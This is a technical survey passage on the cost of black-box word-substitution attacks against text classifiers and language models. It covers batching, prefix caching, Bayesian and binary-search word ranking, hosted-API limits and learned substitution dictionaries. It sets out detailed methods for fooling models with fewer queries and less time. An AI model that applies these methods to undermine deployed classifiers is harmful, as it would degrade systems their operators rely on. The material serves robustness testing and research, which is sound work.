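Even an attack that changes one word at a time can send all the queries of a round together. The time saved depends on how much of the hardware a single query already uses. With a large model and a long text, one query can occupy a whole GPU, and avoiding repeated computation then saves more time than making batches larger.

### Why a batch costs less than separate queries

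To answer a query, a GPU reads the model's weights from its memory and uses them in calculations on every token. It reads the weights once per batch, so the queries in a batch share the time this takes. The amount of calculation still grows with the number of tokens.

Suppose the victim has 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, and the GPU can read 2 terabytes and perform 300 trillion operations per second, roughly the specifications of Nvidia's A100. Reading the 14 gigabytes of weights takes 7 milliseconds. At two operations per parameter, the calculations take 0.047 milliseconds per token. The GPU reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower process determines the total time. Up to about 150 tokens, reading is slower, so extra tokens add almost no time. Beyond that, the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

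| Query | Tokens | 32 queries in turn | One batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence, no instruction | 25 | 224 ms | 37 ms |
| Short sentence, 100-token instruction | 125 | 224 ms | 187 ms |
| Long review, 100-token instruction | 400 | 597 ms | 597 ms |

These are minimum times, because GPUs rarely reach full speed, especially on small batches, and every call has a fixed overhead for preparing the text and starting the calculations. Batching therefore saves some time on long reviews too, but it cuts the running time by a much smaller proportion than the number of calls.

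The threshold of 150 tokens is the same for a smaller model, because both times shrink with the number of parameters. The overhead shrinks much less. On BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, the calculations for 400 tokens would take only 0.3 milliseconds at this speed, so the overhead can easily take longer. Batching therefore tends to help more on BERT than on the large models where attacks are slowest.

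The same arithmetic suggests that sending queries one at a time can't explain most of the long running times in *TF-Attack*. If BERT-Attack made 454 queries of about 280 tokens each, an A100 at full speed could process them one at a time in about six seconds, but *TF-Attack* reports 1,126 seconds. A slower GPU, or a model too large for the GPU's memory, might explain the difference.

Memory also limits the size of a batch. For each token in a text, a language model computes keys and values, which are numbers it uses when processing later tokens. The GPU has to store these numbers, called the KV cache, for every query it is processing. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an Nvidia L4, a small data-centre GPU, has room for at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens after loading Llama-3.1-8B. That is about 61,000 tokens,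 or 150 queries of 400 tokens. The real limit is lower, because the calculation leaves out the memory used by the software and intermediate results. If a round doesn't fit, the GPU can process it in parts, which adds little time when each part is large enough to keep the GPU busy.

### What prefix caching saves

Most large language models let each token draw only on the tokens before it. Two queries that begin with the same tokens therefore have identical keys and values for those tokens, and the software running the model can compute them once and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. *When Fancy Eviction Fails* (2026) explains that a token's stored keys and values can be reused only if everything before that token matches exactly.

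The ranking stage of an attack suits this well, since its queries differ from the original text by one word each. Suppose a 100-token instruction comes before a 300-token text, and each word is one token. Without caching, the 300 ranking queries contain

300 × 399 = 119,700

tokens. When the attack deletes word *i*, the instruction and the first *i* − 1 words stay the same, so the model has to process only the 300 − *i* words that follow. Over all the deletions, that makes

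299 + 298 + … + 1 + 0 = 44,850

tokens, plus 400 for the original text. The saving is about 62%. Masking words instead of deleting them adds one token per query and hardly changes the result.

For an instruction of *p* tokens and a text of *n* tokens, caching reduces the number of tokens the model processes by a factor of about 2(1 + *p*/*n*). The reduction is larger when the instruction is long relative to the text.

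| Instruction | Text | Tokens without caching | Tokens with caching | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 89,700 | 44,850 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 300 | 119,700 | 44,850 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 389,700 | 44,850 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 25 | 3,100 | 300 | 10.3 |

These figures exclude tokens that come after the text, such as "Sentiment:" or the markers that open the model's reply. The model has to process those tokens again in every query, so 20 of them would add 6,000 to both totals. If the whole 100-token instruction came after the text, caching would save only 37%. A tester can move the instruction to the front, but if the prompt is part of a product under test, moving it changes the system being tested.

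The software also affects how much of a prefix the model can reuse. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation* compares two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only whole blocks, while SGLang can reuse a prefix of any length. In the example, reusing only whole blocks adds about 2,300 tokens to process, or 5%.

Caching helps in the replacement stage too. If an attack tries 20 candidates for a word in the middle of the text, each query needs about 150 new tokens instead of 400. Once the attack has replaced a word, the stored data for everything after that word can't be reused. *PCR* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt made of several documents, where changing the first means the model has to process the later ones again, even if they are the same as before. But the query that tested the successful replacement has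 already produced new data for the entire edited text, and the next round can use it if the software has kept it. For ten words with 20 candidates each, caching reduces the replacement stage from 80,000 tokens to about 30,000, and the whole attack from 200,000 to 75,000.

Batching becomes more useful once caching has made the queries shorter. On the A100 from the earlier calculation, the 300 ranking queries take at least 5.6 seconds without caching, whether or not the tester batches them. With caching, they take 2.6 seconds one at a time and 2.1 seconds in a batch. Batching now helps because many of the queries have fewer than 150 new tokens to process.

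The measured gain from caching varies widely on other kinds of work. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that caching raised the throughput of Qwen3-8B by a factor of 1.74 when requests shared a prefix. In another test, where 40 queries shared about 3,000 tokens, caching cut the average time per query by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3. Caching gave almost no gain when identical prompts were already running in one batch, because the software had avoided much of the repeated work in another way. A tester could make sure that the ranking queries reuse stored data by sending the original text just before them, which would add one short wait. No published word-substitution attack appears to report running times with prefix caching.

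Sharing a prefix also saves memory. If requests of 4,096 tokens share 90% of their text, the L4 can hold 139 of them instead of 15. The ranking round in the example would need space for 120,000 tokens without sharing, about twice what the GPU can hold, but only 45,000 with it. *Requests of a Feather Must Flock Together* (2026) also found that batches with a common prefix run faster, because the GPU uses less cached data at once and can keep more of it in its fastest memory. A tester who attacks several texts at once should therefore try to keep the queries for each text in the same batch.

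The stored prefixes share GPU memory with the model's weights and intermediate results. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) notes that these take up most of the memory even on GPUs with 80 to 192 gigabytes. If the software discards a text's prefix between rounds to free memory, the model has to compute it again. This risk seems moderate for short prompts, since caching still helped in the test with 40 queries when the software could use only 25% of the GPU's memory.

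BERT-style models can't use prefix caching. Each layer of BERT uses the words on both sides of each word, so deleting the last word of a review changes the internal values for the first word too, and the model has to process the full text for every query. TextAttack's cache of past results works with any victim model, but it helps only when an attack repeats a whole text. To use both kinds of caching, a tester would have to write a model wrapper that passes TextAttack's queries to a program such as vLLM.

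### Choosing a batch in Blockwise Bayesian Attack

Batching a greedy attack doesn't change which queries it makes. Lee and colleagues' Blockwise Bayesian Attack is instead designed to choose a small batch of queries that is as informative as possible. Its surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the victim's scores, learns from each answer which positions matter, rather than relying on a ranking of every word at the start.

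The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty for any text in the search space. It assumes that texts with more words in common have more similar scores. For two texts, the assumed similarity is proportional to

exp(−Σ 1/*β*_i)

where the sum covers the positions at which their words differ. Each position has its own *β*, which the program estimates from the answers so far. If *β* is 10, changing the word multiplies the similarity by 0.90, so the surrogate expects little effect on the score. If *β* is 0.5, the factor is only 0.14, and the position probably matters.

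The attack divides the text into blocks of 40 words. It deletes each block in turn to see which has the most influence, which takes five queries for a text of 200 words instead of 200. Starting with the most influential block, it tries some random combinations of substitutes, then repeats the following steps:

1. It fits the surrogate to the answers for this block.
2. It considers texts that differ by one word from the best text so far, and estimates how much each is likely to improve the score.
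3. It keeps the 100 most promising texts and selects four of them to send together.

When the label changes, a final stage looks for a successful text with fewer changed words.

The simplest method is to choose the four texts with the highest estimated improvement, but these estimates may all share the same error, because the surrogate makes them before receiving any of the four answers. If it wrongly rates the word "charming" as important, all four queries might test substitutes for that word. A search that sent one query at a time would probably have tried another word after the first poor result.

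Lee and colleagues therefore use a determinantal point process, a method that favours varied sets. It starts with the most promising text and adds texts that maximise the determinant of the surrogate's covariance matrix. For two texts with the same uncertainty *v* and correlation *ρ*, this determinant is *v*²(1 − *ρ*²), so it is largest when their scores are uncorrelated. If the program has scored only the current text, substitutes for different words have a correlation of zero in this surrogate, while substitutes for the same word have a positive correlation of up to 0.5. The method therefore tends to spread the batch over several positions, and it also favours texts whose scores are very uncertain.

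An ablation compared this selection with two alternatives, using WordNet synonyms and leaving out the final stage. The table gives the success rate and average number of queries. LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Victim and test set | One query at a time | Four most promising | Four diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 76.1%, 126 | 75.9%, 133 | 77.4%, 124 |
| LSTM, AG News | 73.5%, 127 | 74.3%, 127 | 83.2%, 86 |
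| BERT, MR | 88.5%, 26 | 87.1%, 28 | 88.3%, 25 |
| LSTM, MR | 93.9%, 18 | 93.6%, 20 | 94.2%, 17 |

For BERT on AG News, the difference between the diverse batch and single queries is about six texts out of 469, which could easily be chance. Waiting for four answers at a time barely weakened the attack and cut the number of rounds to roughly a quarter. The large improvement for the LSTM on AG News is harder to explain, since a search that sees every answer before its next query has more information than one that queries in batches. Perhaps the single-query search kept testing similar texts, while the diverse batches made the attack try different ones.

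Batches of four are small, so the Bayesian attack may need more rounds than TextFooler even though it makes fewer queries. On IMDB, with TextFooler's synonyms and BERT as the victim, the complete Bayesian attack averaged 339 queries and TextFooler 712. In batches of four, 339 queries take about 85 rounds. TextFooler changed about 21 words per review, so it could finish in little more than 22 rounds if it rarely tried a word without changing it. The Bayesian attack therefore suits a victim for which each query fills the GPU, as a long review does on a model with 7 billion parameters. If the hardware can process dozens of queries almost as fast as one, TextFooler may finish first.

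Lee and colleagues used a batch size of four in all their experiments, so it is unclear how much larger the batches could be before the attack needed many more queries. They also didn't test a large language model. Their largest victim models, BERT-large and XLNet-large, have only a few hundred million parameters. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, the attack succeeded against BERT-large on 94.7% of texts with 657 queries, while PWWS succeeded on 75.1% with 1,206 queries.

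### SCALA and tensor-based parallelisation

At the other extreme, an attack can send almost all its queries in a few very large rounds. SCALA's "tensor-based" parallelisation seems to work this way, judging by earlier tools from the same researchers. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers by passing many altered images through the network as a single block of numbers, or tensor. For 20 images of 784 pixels each, the block covered every choice of one pixel to change, 15,680 in total. They count the block as a single query, whereas most papers on text attacks would count every altered input.

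Sun and Ruan (2023), in *TextVerifier*, applied the idea to text. Their tool estimates the smallest number of words that an attack must change to alter the label, and it produces adversarial examples along the way. Its simplest version needs only four rounds:

1. It tries every substitute for every eligible word, one change per text. If any of these changes the label, the search is over.
2. It sorts the words by the effect of their best substitutes, then builds one text with the first replacement, another with the first two, and so on. The program sends them all and keeps the first that succeeds.
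3. It restores each changed word separately to find out which ones contribute least.
4. It restores the words cumulatively, starting with the least useful, and keeps the text with the most original words that still changes the label.

The first two steps resemble the two-round form of PWWS. The last two show how an attack can put words back without a separate round for each word.

SCALA's full name, "Synonym-based desCending And repLace-back Ascending", suggests that it follows the same procedure, making substitutions in descending order of effect and restoring original words in ascending order. Brucker, in *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, reports that the tests included fine-tuned large language models and that SCALA changed the fewest words. Neither this account nor the abstract by Sun and colleagues gives running times.

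An attack with few rounds can still be slow on a large model. For a text of 200 words with 20 candidates each, the first round in *TextVerifier* has 4,001 queries, including the original text. If the label changes after 15 replacements, the attack needs about 4,230 queries in total, compared with 401 for greedy search with ranking. Assuming one token per word and no instruction, the A100 from the earlier calculation would need at least 39 seconds for the four-round attack and less than 4 seconds for the greedy one. Prefix caching would roughly halve both times. Like PWWS, the four-round attack would be faster than greedy search only with very large batches or many GPUs.

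Choosing all the edits based on the original text doesn't seem to produce heavily altered texts. Against BERT, Sun and Ruan's successful attacks changed fewer words on average than those of six other methods on all four test sets. On AG News, their method changed 3.67 words on average, compared with 6.48 for BERT-Attack and 6.67 for PWWS. However, the averages cover only successful attacks, which favours methods that fail on difficult texts, and the comparison doesn't include success rates. Sun and Ruan also limited the length of the texts and the number of synonyms.

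The tool can also test substitutions of two or more words at once, which finds changes that work only in combination. But the number of texts to test grows very quickly. A sentence with 20 eligible words and ten synonyms for each has 19,000 two-word edits, and a text with 200 eligible words and 20 synonyms for each has nearly 8 million. In principle, all of them fit into one round, but that round would be too expensive to run on a large model.

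### One text or a thousand

A tester who wants results for a whole test set can keep the GPU busy by attacking many texts at once, without reducing the number of rounds in each attack. While one attack waits for an answer, the GPU can process queries from the others. With enough attacks running, the total time depends on how much computation they need, and the number of rounds affects only how long each text takes.

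The standard toolkits support a simple form of parallelism by giving each text to a single process. According to TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference*, the parallel mode runs one process per GPU by default, and the setting "num_workers_per_device" allows more. OpenAttack's *AttackEvals API* lists settings for the number of worker processes and the chunk size.

The code in TextAttack's *Attacker Class* gives each process its own copy of the attack, including the victim model, and access to only one GPU. This works well for BERT, but five copies of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes before they process any text, and they can't combine their queries into one batch. A model too large for one GPU can't run in parallel mode. The ordinary mode can also fail if the tester has split the model across GPUs. RealPolitiX (2024) described such an error in a TextAttack bug report, *Attack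 on an HF model split into multiple GPUs*, and solved it by disabling two lines that move the model to a GPU.

For large models, it would be better to run one copy of the victim in a program such as vLLM and let many attacks send queries to it. If ten attacks each send 20 candidates, the program can combine them into a batch of 200. All the attacks could also reuse the stored instruction. Greedy attacks that change ten words in each of 1,000 texts would need about 200 million tokens, or 75 million with prefix caching, if each text has 300 tokens and the instruction has 100. At the A100's full speed, that would take 2.6 hours without caching or about one hour with it. Realistic times would be longer, perhaps at least twice as long, and failed attacks would add to them.

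### Using hosted models

The provider of a hosted model controls the hardware, and which kind of parallelism is useful depends on the provider's terms. The relevant terms are the limit on requests or tokens per minute, whether the provider offers cheaper, delayed processing, the price of cached input, and whether the provider returns probabilities. These terms vary between providers and change often, so the figures in the following examples are illustrative.

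A rate limit makes the total number of queries more important than the number of rounds. With a limit of 1,000 requests per minute, testing 1,000 texts at 501 queries each takes more than eight hours, however the tester arranges them. PWWS would need about 6,600 queries for a text of 300 words with 20 candidates each, so the same test would take four and a half days, even though each attack has only two rounds. Blockwise Bayesian Attack uses small batches and fewer queries, so it works better under such a limit, as long as the tester attacks many texts in parallel.

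With delayed processing, the tester uploads a file of requests and collects the answers later, usually at a lower price. The file can contain queries for every text in the test set, but each round has to wait for the answers from the previous one. If the provider takes up to a day per file, an attack can take as many days as it has rounds.

| Task | Rounds | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking words by deletion | 1 | 1 day |
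| Testing finished texts on another model | 1 | 1 day |
| PWWS in its two-round form | 2 | 2 days |
| The four-round search in *TextVerifier* | 4 | 4 days |
| Greedy search with ranking, ten words tried | 11 | 11 days |
| Blockwise Bayesian Attack, 339 queries in fours | about 85 | 85 days |

A tester could combine the two services by ranking the words through the delayed one and then testing substitutes through the ordinary one.

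Discounts for cached input make the same queries cheaper. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, ranking the words in a 300-token text with a 100-token instruction costs 44% of the undiscounted price. But if the provider caches only prefixes of 1,000 tokens or more, these queries are too short to qualify. A prompt with several worked examples might be long enough.

Score-based attacks also need the probability of each label. In 2022, Lee and colleagues named text-analysis services from Google and Amazon as commercial systems that return prediction scores, but according to Guo and colleagues, most APIs don't return them. Without scores, an attacker learns little from deleting one word at a time, because most deletions leave the label unchanged.

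If the service returns randomly sampled answers, the tester can estimate the score by repeating a query and counting the labels. For a true probability of 0.9, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 36 repetitions, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 900. Ranking 300 words would then take 10,800 or 270,000 requests instead of 300. The tester can send them all in a single round, and the repetitions have identical prompts, so they suit delayed processing and cached input. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, this method takes much more computation, because the model has to generate the reasoning again for every repetition, and neither form of caching saves that work.

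## Comparisons of ways to rank words with fewer queries

Ranking every word by deletion takes one query per word, so an attack that changes only the ten most important words in a 215-word review uses 205 queries on words it leaves unchanged. Several methods search for the important words without scoring all the others. They can save many queries, but most need more rounds, and they often choose words that are less useful to the attack.

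### How BinarySelect finds a word

Ghosh and Rusert modelled BinarySelect on binary search. It tests the text without its first half, then without its second half, and continues in the half whose removal lowers the score more. It splits that half in two and repeats the comparison until one word is left. The table shows the search on the eight-word sentence "A dull plot saved by one superb performance", with invented scores.

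| Round | Words removed | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.90 |
| 1 | A dull plot saved | 0.96 |
| 1 | by one superb performance | 0.20 |
| 2 | by one | 0.88 |
| 2 | superb performance | 0.25 |
| 3 | superb | 0.45 |
| 3 | performance | 0.84 |

The search reaches "superb" after three splits. The program stores every score in a tree, so it doesn't have to start again for the next word. It returns to the unexplored segment with the lowest score, which here is "performance" at 0.84. This is a single word, so the attack can try to replace it without more ranking queries. The next segment would be "by one", which takes two queries to split.

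For a text of *n* words, BinarySelect takes about 2 log₂(*n*) queries to find the first word. Ghosh and Rusert tested it on 1,000 IMDB reviews with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, as the victim model. It needed 17.2 queries on average to find the first word and 57.0 to find ten, while a full ranking took 230.6. It saved little on the much shorter texts of AG News, where finding ten words took 35.9 queries and a full ranking took 39.5.

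Removing many words at once can hide an important one. If "dull" and "superb" were in the same half, removing both might leave the score almost unchanged, and the search would continue in the other half. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the top word in the full ranking wasn't among the first ten that BinarySelect found. Ten words picked at random missed it in 921 reviews.

### Fewer queries but more rounds

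For a 215-word review, BinarySelect replaces one round of about 215 queries with about eight rounds of two queries each. The rounds have to run in sequence because each split has to wait for the one before. Finding ten words takes about 28 rounds.

BinarySelect may take longer than a full ranking when the tester can batch queries to a small victim such as BERT, because a small batch can take almost as long as a large one. In TextAttack's batches of 32, a full ranking of 230 words takes eight calls. BinarySelect needs about eight calls to find a single word and 28 to find ten.

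The result is different for a model with 7 billion parameters, because one long query keeps the GPU busy. In the earlier example of a 300-token review with a 100-token instruction, the full ranking took an A100 at least 5.6 seconds. Sixty BinarySelect queries, roughly enough to find ten words, would take about 1.1 seconds. BinarySelect would also be faster under a limit on requests per minute. But with delayed processing that takes up to a day per file, BinarySelect could take eight days to find just the first word, compared with one day for the full ranking.

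These times are calculated, and no published measurements seem to test them. Ghosh and Rusert give only a general figure of roughly 40 minutes for each combination of attack, victim and test set, mostly on old Nvidia K80 GPUs.

### The cost in success

Ghosh and Rusert compared BinarySelect with a full ranking by using each in the same attack, with WordNet synonyms as candidates. They also varied how many words the attack could change. The next table gives their results for ALBERT on IMDB, where the original accuracy was 97.7%. The last two columns show the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

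| Most words changed | Full ranking: queries, accuracy after attack | BinarySelect: queries, accuracy after attack | Queries per success, full ranking | Queries per success, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 267, 73.7% | 81, 85.2% | 1,090 | 630 |
| 15 | 318, 51.8% | 172, 66.9% | 680 | 550 |
| 30 | 369, 34.2% | 266, 51.4% | 570 | 560 |
| 50 | 417, 24.4% | 356, 37.7% | 560 | 580 |
| no limit | 571, 4.7% | 709, 4.7% | 600 | 740 |

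With at most 15 changes, BinarySelect cut the queries by 46%, but its success rate fell from 47% to 32%. This may be acceptable for a developer who wants adversarial examples to train on, since each one still takes fewer queries. It is a bigger problem for someone measuring robustness, because the same classifier appears to withstand the attack on 67% of texts instead of 52%.

The loss was smaller on Yelp. With BERT as the victim and the same limit of 15, queries fell from 222 to 150 and accuracy after the attack rose from 47.2% to 52.6%. On AG News, BinarySelect saved no queries against BERT, using 127 compared with 125.

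Without a limit on changes, BinarySelect needs more queries than a full ranking. On DistilBERT, the average number of queries for IMDB rose from 407 to 526. A complete tree has almost two segments to score for every word, so an attack that explores most of the tree uses up the queries it saved at the start. A worse ranking of the words can add further queries. Against an LSTM, the number of queries rose from 353 to 756. The extra segments can account for only about 230 of the additional 403, so the attack must also have tried more replacements.

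Ideally, a tester would use BinarySelect for texts that need few changes and a full ranking for the rest. Ghosh and Rusert measured the potential saving by giving the program the number of changes each text would need. With the dividing line at 30 changes, the average on DistilBERT fell from 407 to 341 queries without lowering the success rate. They then tried to predict the easy texts from the victim model's confidence in its original answer, but this took at least 419 queries, more than ranking every text in full.

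### Splitting into more parts

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* extends BinarySelect in several ways. The simplest, N-nary Select, divides each segment into *N* parts instead of two. If *N* equals the number of words, the method becomes an ordinary full ranking. Intermediate values of *N* can save many rounds for few extra queries, as a calculation for a 216-word text shows.

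| Parts per split | Rounds to find the first word | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 15 | 2 | 30 |
| 216 | 1 | 216 |

When the attack could change at most 15 words, the measurements roughly agreed with this. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, splitting into six parts took 139 queries per text with a 39% success rate, and splitting into two took 141 with a 37% success rate. Splitting into six therefore looks better, because each search needs fewer than half as many rounds.

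Without a limit, the number of queries rose with more parts per split, from 484 for two parts to 569 for six and 732 for 24. This is surprising because a complete tree with six parts per split has only about 1.2 segments per word, compared with 2 for halving. Perhaps the program also divides segments of two or three words into six parts and sends queries for the empty ones.

Hybrid Select splits the text only until a segment contains at most 10% of the words, then scores each word in that segment. With three parts per split, the search narrows a 200-word text to segments of about 67, then 22, then 7 words. Finding the first word takes nine queries for the splits and seven for the words, in four rounds.

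The sentence-level version first removes each sentence in turn to find the most important one, then ranks the words in that sentence. For a review with 12 sentences of 18 words each, it would send 12 queries in the first round and 18 in the second, for a total of 30. Removing a whole sentence also leaves the others intact.

For each text length, Dynamic Select uses the *N* that needed the fewest queries on a separate set of texts. On IMDB, this *N* was three for reviews of up to 600 words, so the method rarely differs from always splitting into three. Choosing *N* also requires trial attacks, and the published averages presumably exclude their queries.

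The next table compares these methods on IMDB with no limit on changes. Each succeeded on 97% to 100% of texts. The query counts cover successful attacks only, and the percentages give the share of words changed.

| Method | DistilBERT | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 425, 7% | 430, 7% |
| BinarySelect | 484, 9% | 547, 10% |
| N-nary, three parts | 461, 8% | 492, 10% |
| Hybrid, three parts | 392, 8% | 427, 10% |
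| Sentence-level hybrid, three parts | 362, 9% | 454, 10% |
| Dynamic | 456, 8% | 497, 9% |
| Dynamic and hybrid combined | 395, 8% | 415, 9% |

The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to 25.82%, and its example is a fall from 484 queries to 362. The 484 queries are for BinarySelect, which needed more queries in this setting than the 425 for a full ranking. Compared with the full ranking, the saving is 15%. On Llama 3, the best variant saved only 15 queries out of 430, or about 3%.

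The reduction was larger on GPT-2, where the sentence-level hybrid cut the average from 593 queries to 428, but the success rate also rose from 90% to 98%. With no limit on changes, every method should eventually try every word, so the order in which words are tried is unlikely to explain such a large rise on its own.

For Llama 3, the small saving in queries comes with many more rounds. With a full ranking, changing 7% of a 215-word review means about 15 edits. That takes 16 rounds if every attempted word changes, with one round for the ranking and one for each edit. The best variant changes about 19 words. According to the published pseudocode, it scores the words in a segment again before each edit, so it needs at least two rounds per edit, or 38 in total, plus the rounds for splitting.

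The same pseudocode suggests why these methods change more words. It removes segments from the current, edited text, but the tree still holds scores from earlier versions. Suppose three edits have lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.70. Removing an unimportant segment now gives about 0.70, while an important segment scored at the start may still be stored with 0.80. The program picks the segment with the lowest score, so it chooses the unimportant one. Storing the drop in score instead of the score itself would avoid most of this error.

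The query counts for the combined method also need checking. It splits most IMDB reviews into three parts, as the three-part hybrid does. Yet in attacks on DistilBERT limited to three word changes, the paper lists 22 queries per text for the combined method and 49 for the hybrid, with nearly the same success rate. The two programs may count queries differently. This matters because the combined method gives the best result on Llama 3.

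### What averages over successful attacks hide

When almost every attack succeeds, leaving out the failures barely changes the average number of queries. For the full ranking on DistilBERT, the average is 425 queries over successful attacks and 433 over all attacks. When the number of words an attack can change is limited, many attacks fail, and the choice of average affects the result much more. The appendix of *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* gives both averages for attacks that could change at most 15 words.

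| Measure, DistilBERT on IMDB | Full ranking | Sentence-level hybrid, three parts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per successful attack, failures left out | 250 | 81 | 68% |
| Queries per text, all attacks | 279 | 128 | 54% |
| All queries divided by successes | about 500 | about 315 | 37% |
| Success rate | 56% | 41% | – |

The hybrid looks best in the first row because that row omits the queries for the 59% of texts on which the hybrid failed, and because the full ranking's average probably includes harder texts. Counting only successes also increases BinarySelect's saving from 46% to 61% in the results for ALBERT with the same limit, for the same reasons.

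One remedy is to compare query counts only on texts that both methods attack successfully. Another is to give every method the same number of queries and count its successes, as Yoo and colleagues did in part of their benchmark.

### Earlier ways to save queries

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that uses no queries to rank words. It picks both words and substitutes at random, keeps any change that helps, and goes through the text repeatedly. Under strict limits on changes in meaning, it succeeded against BERT on 17.3% of MR texts with 15 queries, while an attack that ranked words by deletion succeeded on 17.0% with 30. Without these limits, the random attack succeeded on 98.7% with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words instead of 16.4%.

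Random choice did well under the strict limits because there was little to choose from. Berger and colleagues calculated that words in their vocabulary had 0.72 permitted neighbours on average, or 2.63 counting only words with at least one. This means only about 27% of words had a substitute. A tester could look up substitutes first and rank only the words that have them. If words in real texts have substitutes at a similar rate, this would save nearly three quarters of the ranking queries without adding rounds.

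Long texts are harder for the random attack. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it against BERT on IMDB reviews. It used 125 queries per review but left BERT's accuracy at 62.8%, while their own attack used 502 queries and lowered accuracy to 11.7%.

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reduces the number of queries needed for rankings that test substitutes for every word, as PWWS does. A separate attention model, trained on other data, estimates each word's importance in a single pass. The attack then groups substitutes with a hashing method that gives similar sentences the same short code, and queries the victim with one substitute from each group. A word's final score is its attention weight multiplied by the largest drop that any of these substitutes causes.

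On IMDB with BERT, the method took 563 queries with PWWS's synonyms, compared with 1,584 for PWWS itself, and the success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. With TextFooler's synonyms, the saving was smaller, from 1,130 to 750. Unlike BinarySelect, the method doesn't need extra rounds, because all its ranking queries are variations on the original text. It was also faster, taking one hour to attack 500 Yelp reviews, compared with three for PWWS and two and a half for TextFooler.

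In an ablation by Maheshwary and colleagues, putting the words in random order instead of ranking them slightly reduced the number of queries on IMDB, from 563 to 508. But it also lowered the attack's success rate from 96.4% to 90.5% and raised the share of words changed from 7.5% to 13.3%.

PARSE, by Zhan and colleagues, needs fewer queries than full greedy search but more than an ordinary ranking with masked words. It groups the words whose positions in the ranking shift when the least important word is deleted, and replaces each group as a unit. In a test on Yelp reviews with a small convolutional network, the most thorough version of PARSE needed 1,065 queries and full greedy search needed 3,327, with similar success. The version of PARSE that used the fewest queries needed 378, compared with 221 for the ordinary ranking, and raised the success rate from 91.8% to 93.2%. PARSE has to rank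 the words twice to find the groups, which probably accounts for most of the extra queries, since these reviews averaged about 133 words.

BufferSearch saves queries when it tests substitutes and leaves the ranking unchanged. It keeps a table of how much each substitute for a word lowered the score in earlier texts. When the word appears again, the attack uses a statistical test to pick out the substitutes that did clearly better than most, and tries only those. Lv and colleagues report that on IMDB with BERT, BufferSearch used 502 queries on average, compared with 694 for TextFooler, and that accuracy after the attack was almost the same (11.7% compared with 11.2%). Over nine combinations of victim model and test set, it used 32.6% fewer queries on average.

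This makes each round smaller but doesn't reduce the number of rounds. It also makes each attack depend on earlier ones, so a tester who starts a thousand attacks at once has no table to use at first. Filling the table beforehand would solve this and doesn't seem to require many texts. When Lv and colleagues collected results from 1,000 to 10,000 other reviews, the larger tables improved the attack only slightly.

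## Tests of attacks that learn beforehand or use other models

BufferSearch saves queries by recording which substitutes worked in earlier attacks. A tester can also do most of this learning before the test starts, or create the altered texts using other models and query the victim model only to check them. Both approaches reduce the queries and rounds in the test itself. However, learning beforehand also takes queries, and texts created using other models often fail against the victim.

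### A dictionary of substitutions

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of word swaps that tend to change a sentiment classifier's answer. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, leaving out stop words and names, and attacked reviews containing each word with a modified version of TextFooler. They recorded the swaps that changed the label and gave each one a score:

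fall in confidence + LIME score + frequency − loss of similarity

The LIME score estimates how much the new word contributes to the change, using a simple linear model fitted to the victim model's answers. Frequency is the number of times the swap changed the label, divided by the number of times the program replaced that word. Swaps also gain or lose points depending on how well they work in later attacks.

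Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries because few swaps work in both directions. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" may have no effect on a negative review.

In the test, the attack makes the highest-scoring swaps that fit the text until the label changes or it has tried 30 swaps. It then restores the original words one by one to see which changes are unnecessary. It doesn't rank words by deleting each one, so a longer text doesn't automatically need more queries. The next table gives results for IMDB with BERT as the victim model.

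| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97.39% | 1,439 | 104.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 99.58% | 787 | 84.3 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 107 | 22.1 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 39 | 10.6 |
| Dictionary as built | 98.51% | 29.11 | 8.9 |
| Dictionary after 2,000 further attacks | 99.70% | 27.49 | 8.7 |

E2A also learns beforehand, but only which words to replace, not which substitutes work best.

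The dictionary used 74% fewer queries than TextFooler but only 60% less time. It took 0.32 seconds per query, about nine times as long as TextFooler and BERT-Attack took in the original BERT-Attack paper, so much of the time was probably spent on work other than querying the victim. On a large victim, the time saving might be closer to the query saving, but Enhos and colleagues didn't test one.

TextFooler's 107 queries are hard to explain, since Jin and colleagues reported 1,134 for IMDB reviews. Either the reviews were much shorter or the programs counted queries differently. The test may also favour the dictionary, because some reviews may have been used for both learning and testing. Enhos and colleagues built the dictionary from the full IMDB dataset and took the 2,000 further reviews from the test set.

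Five English teachers gave the altered texts their original label 95.6% of the time. They rated their similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and often described the altered texts as clunky or unnatural.

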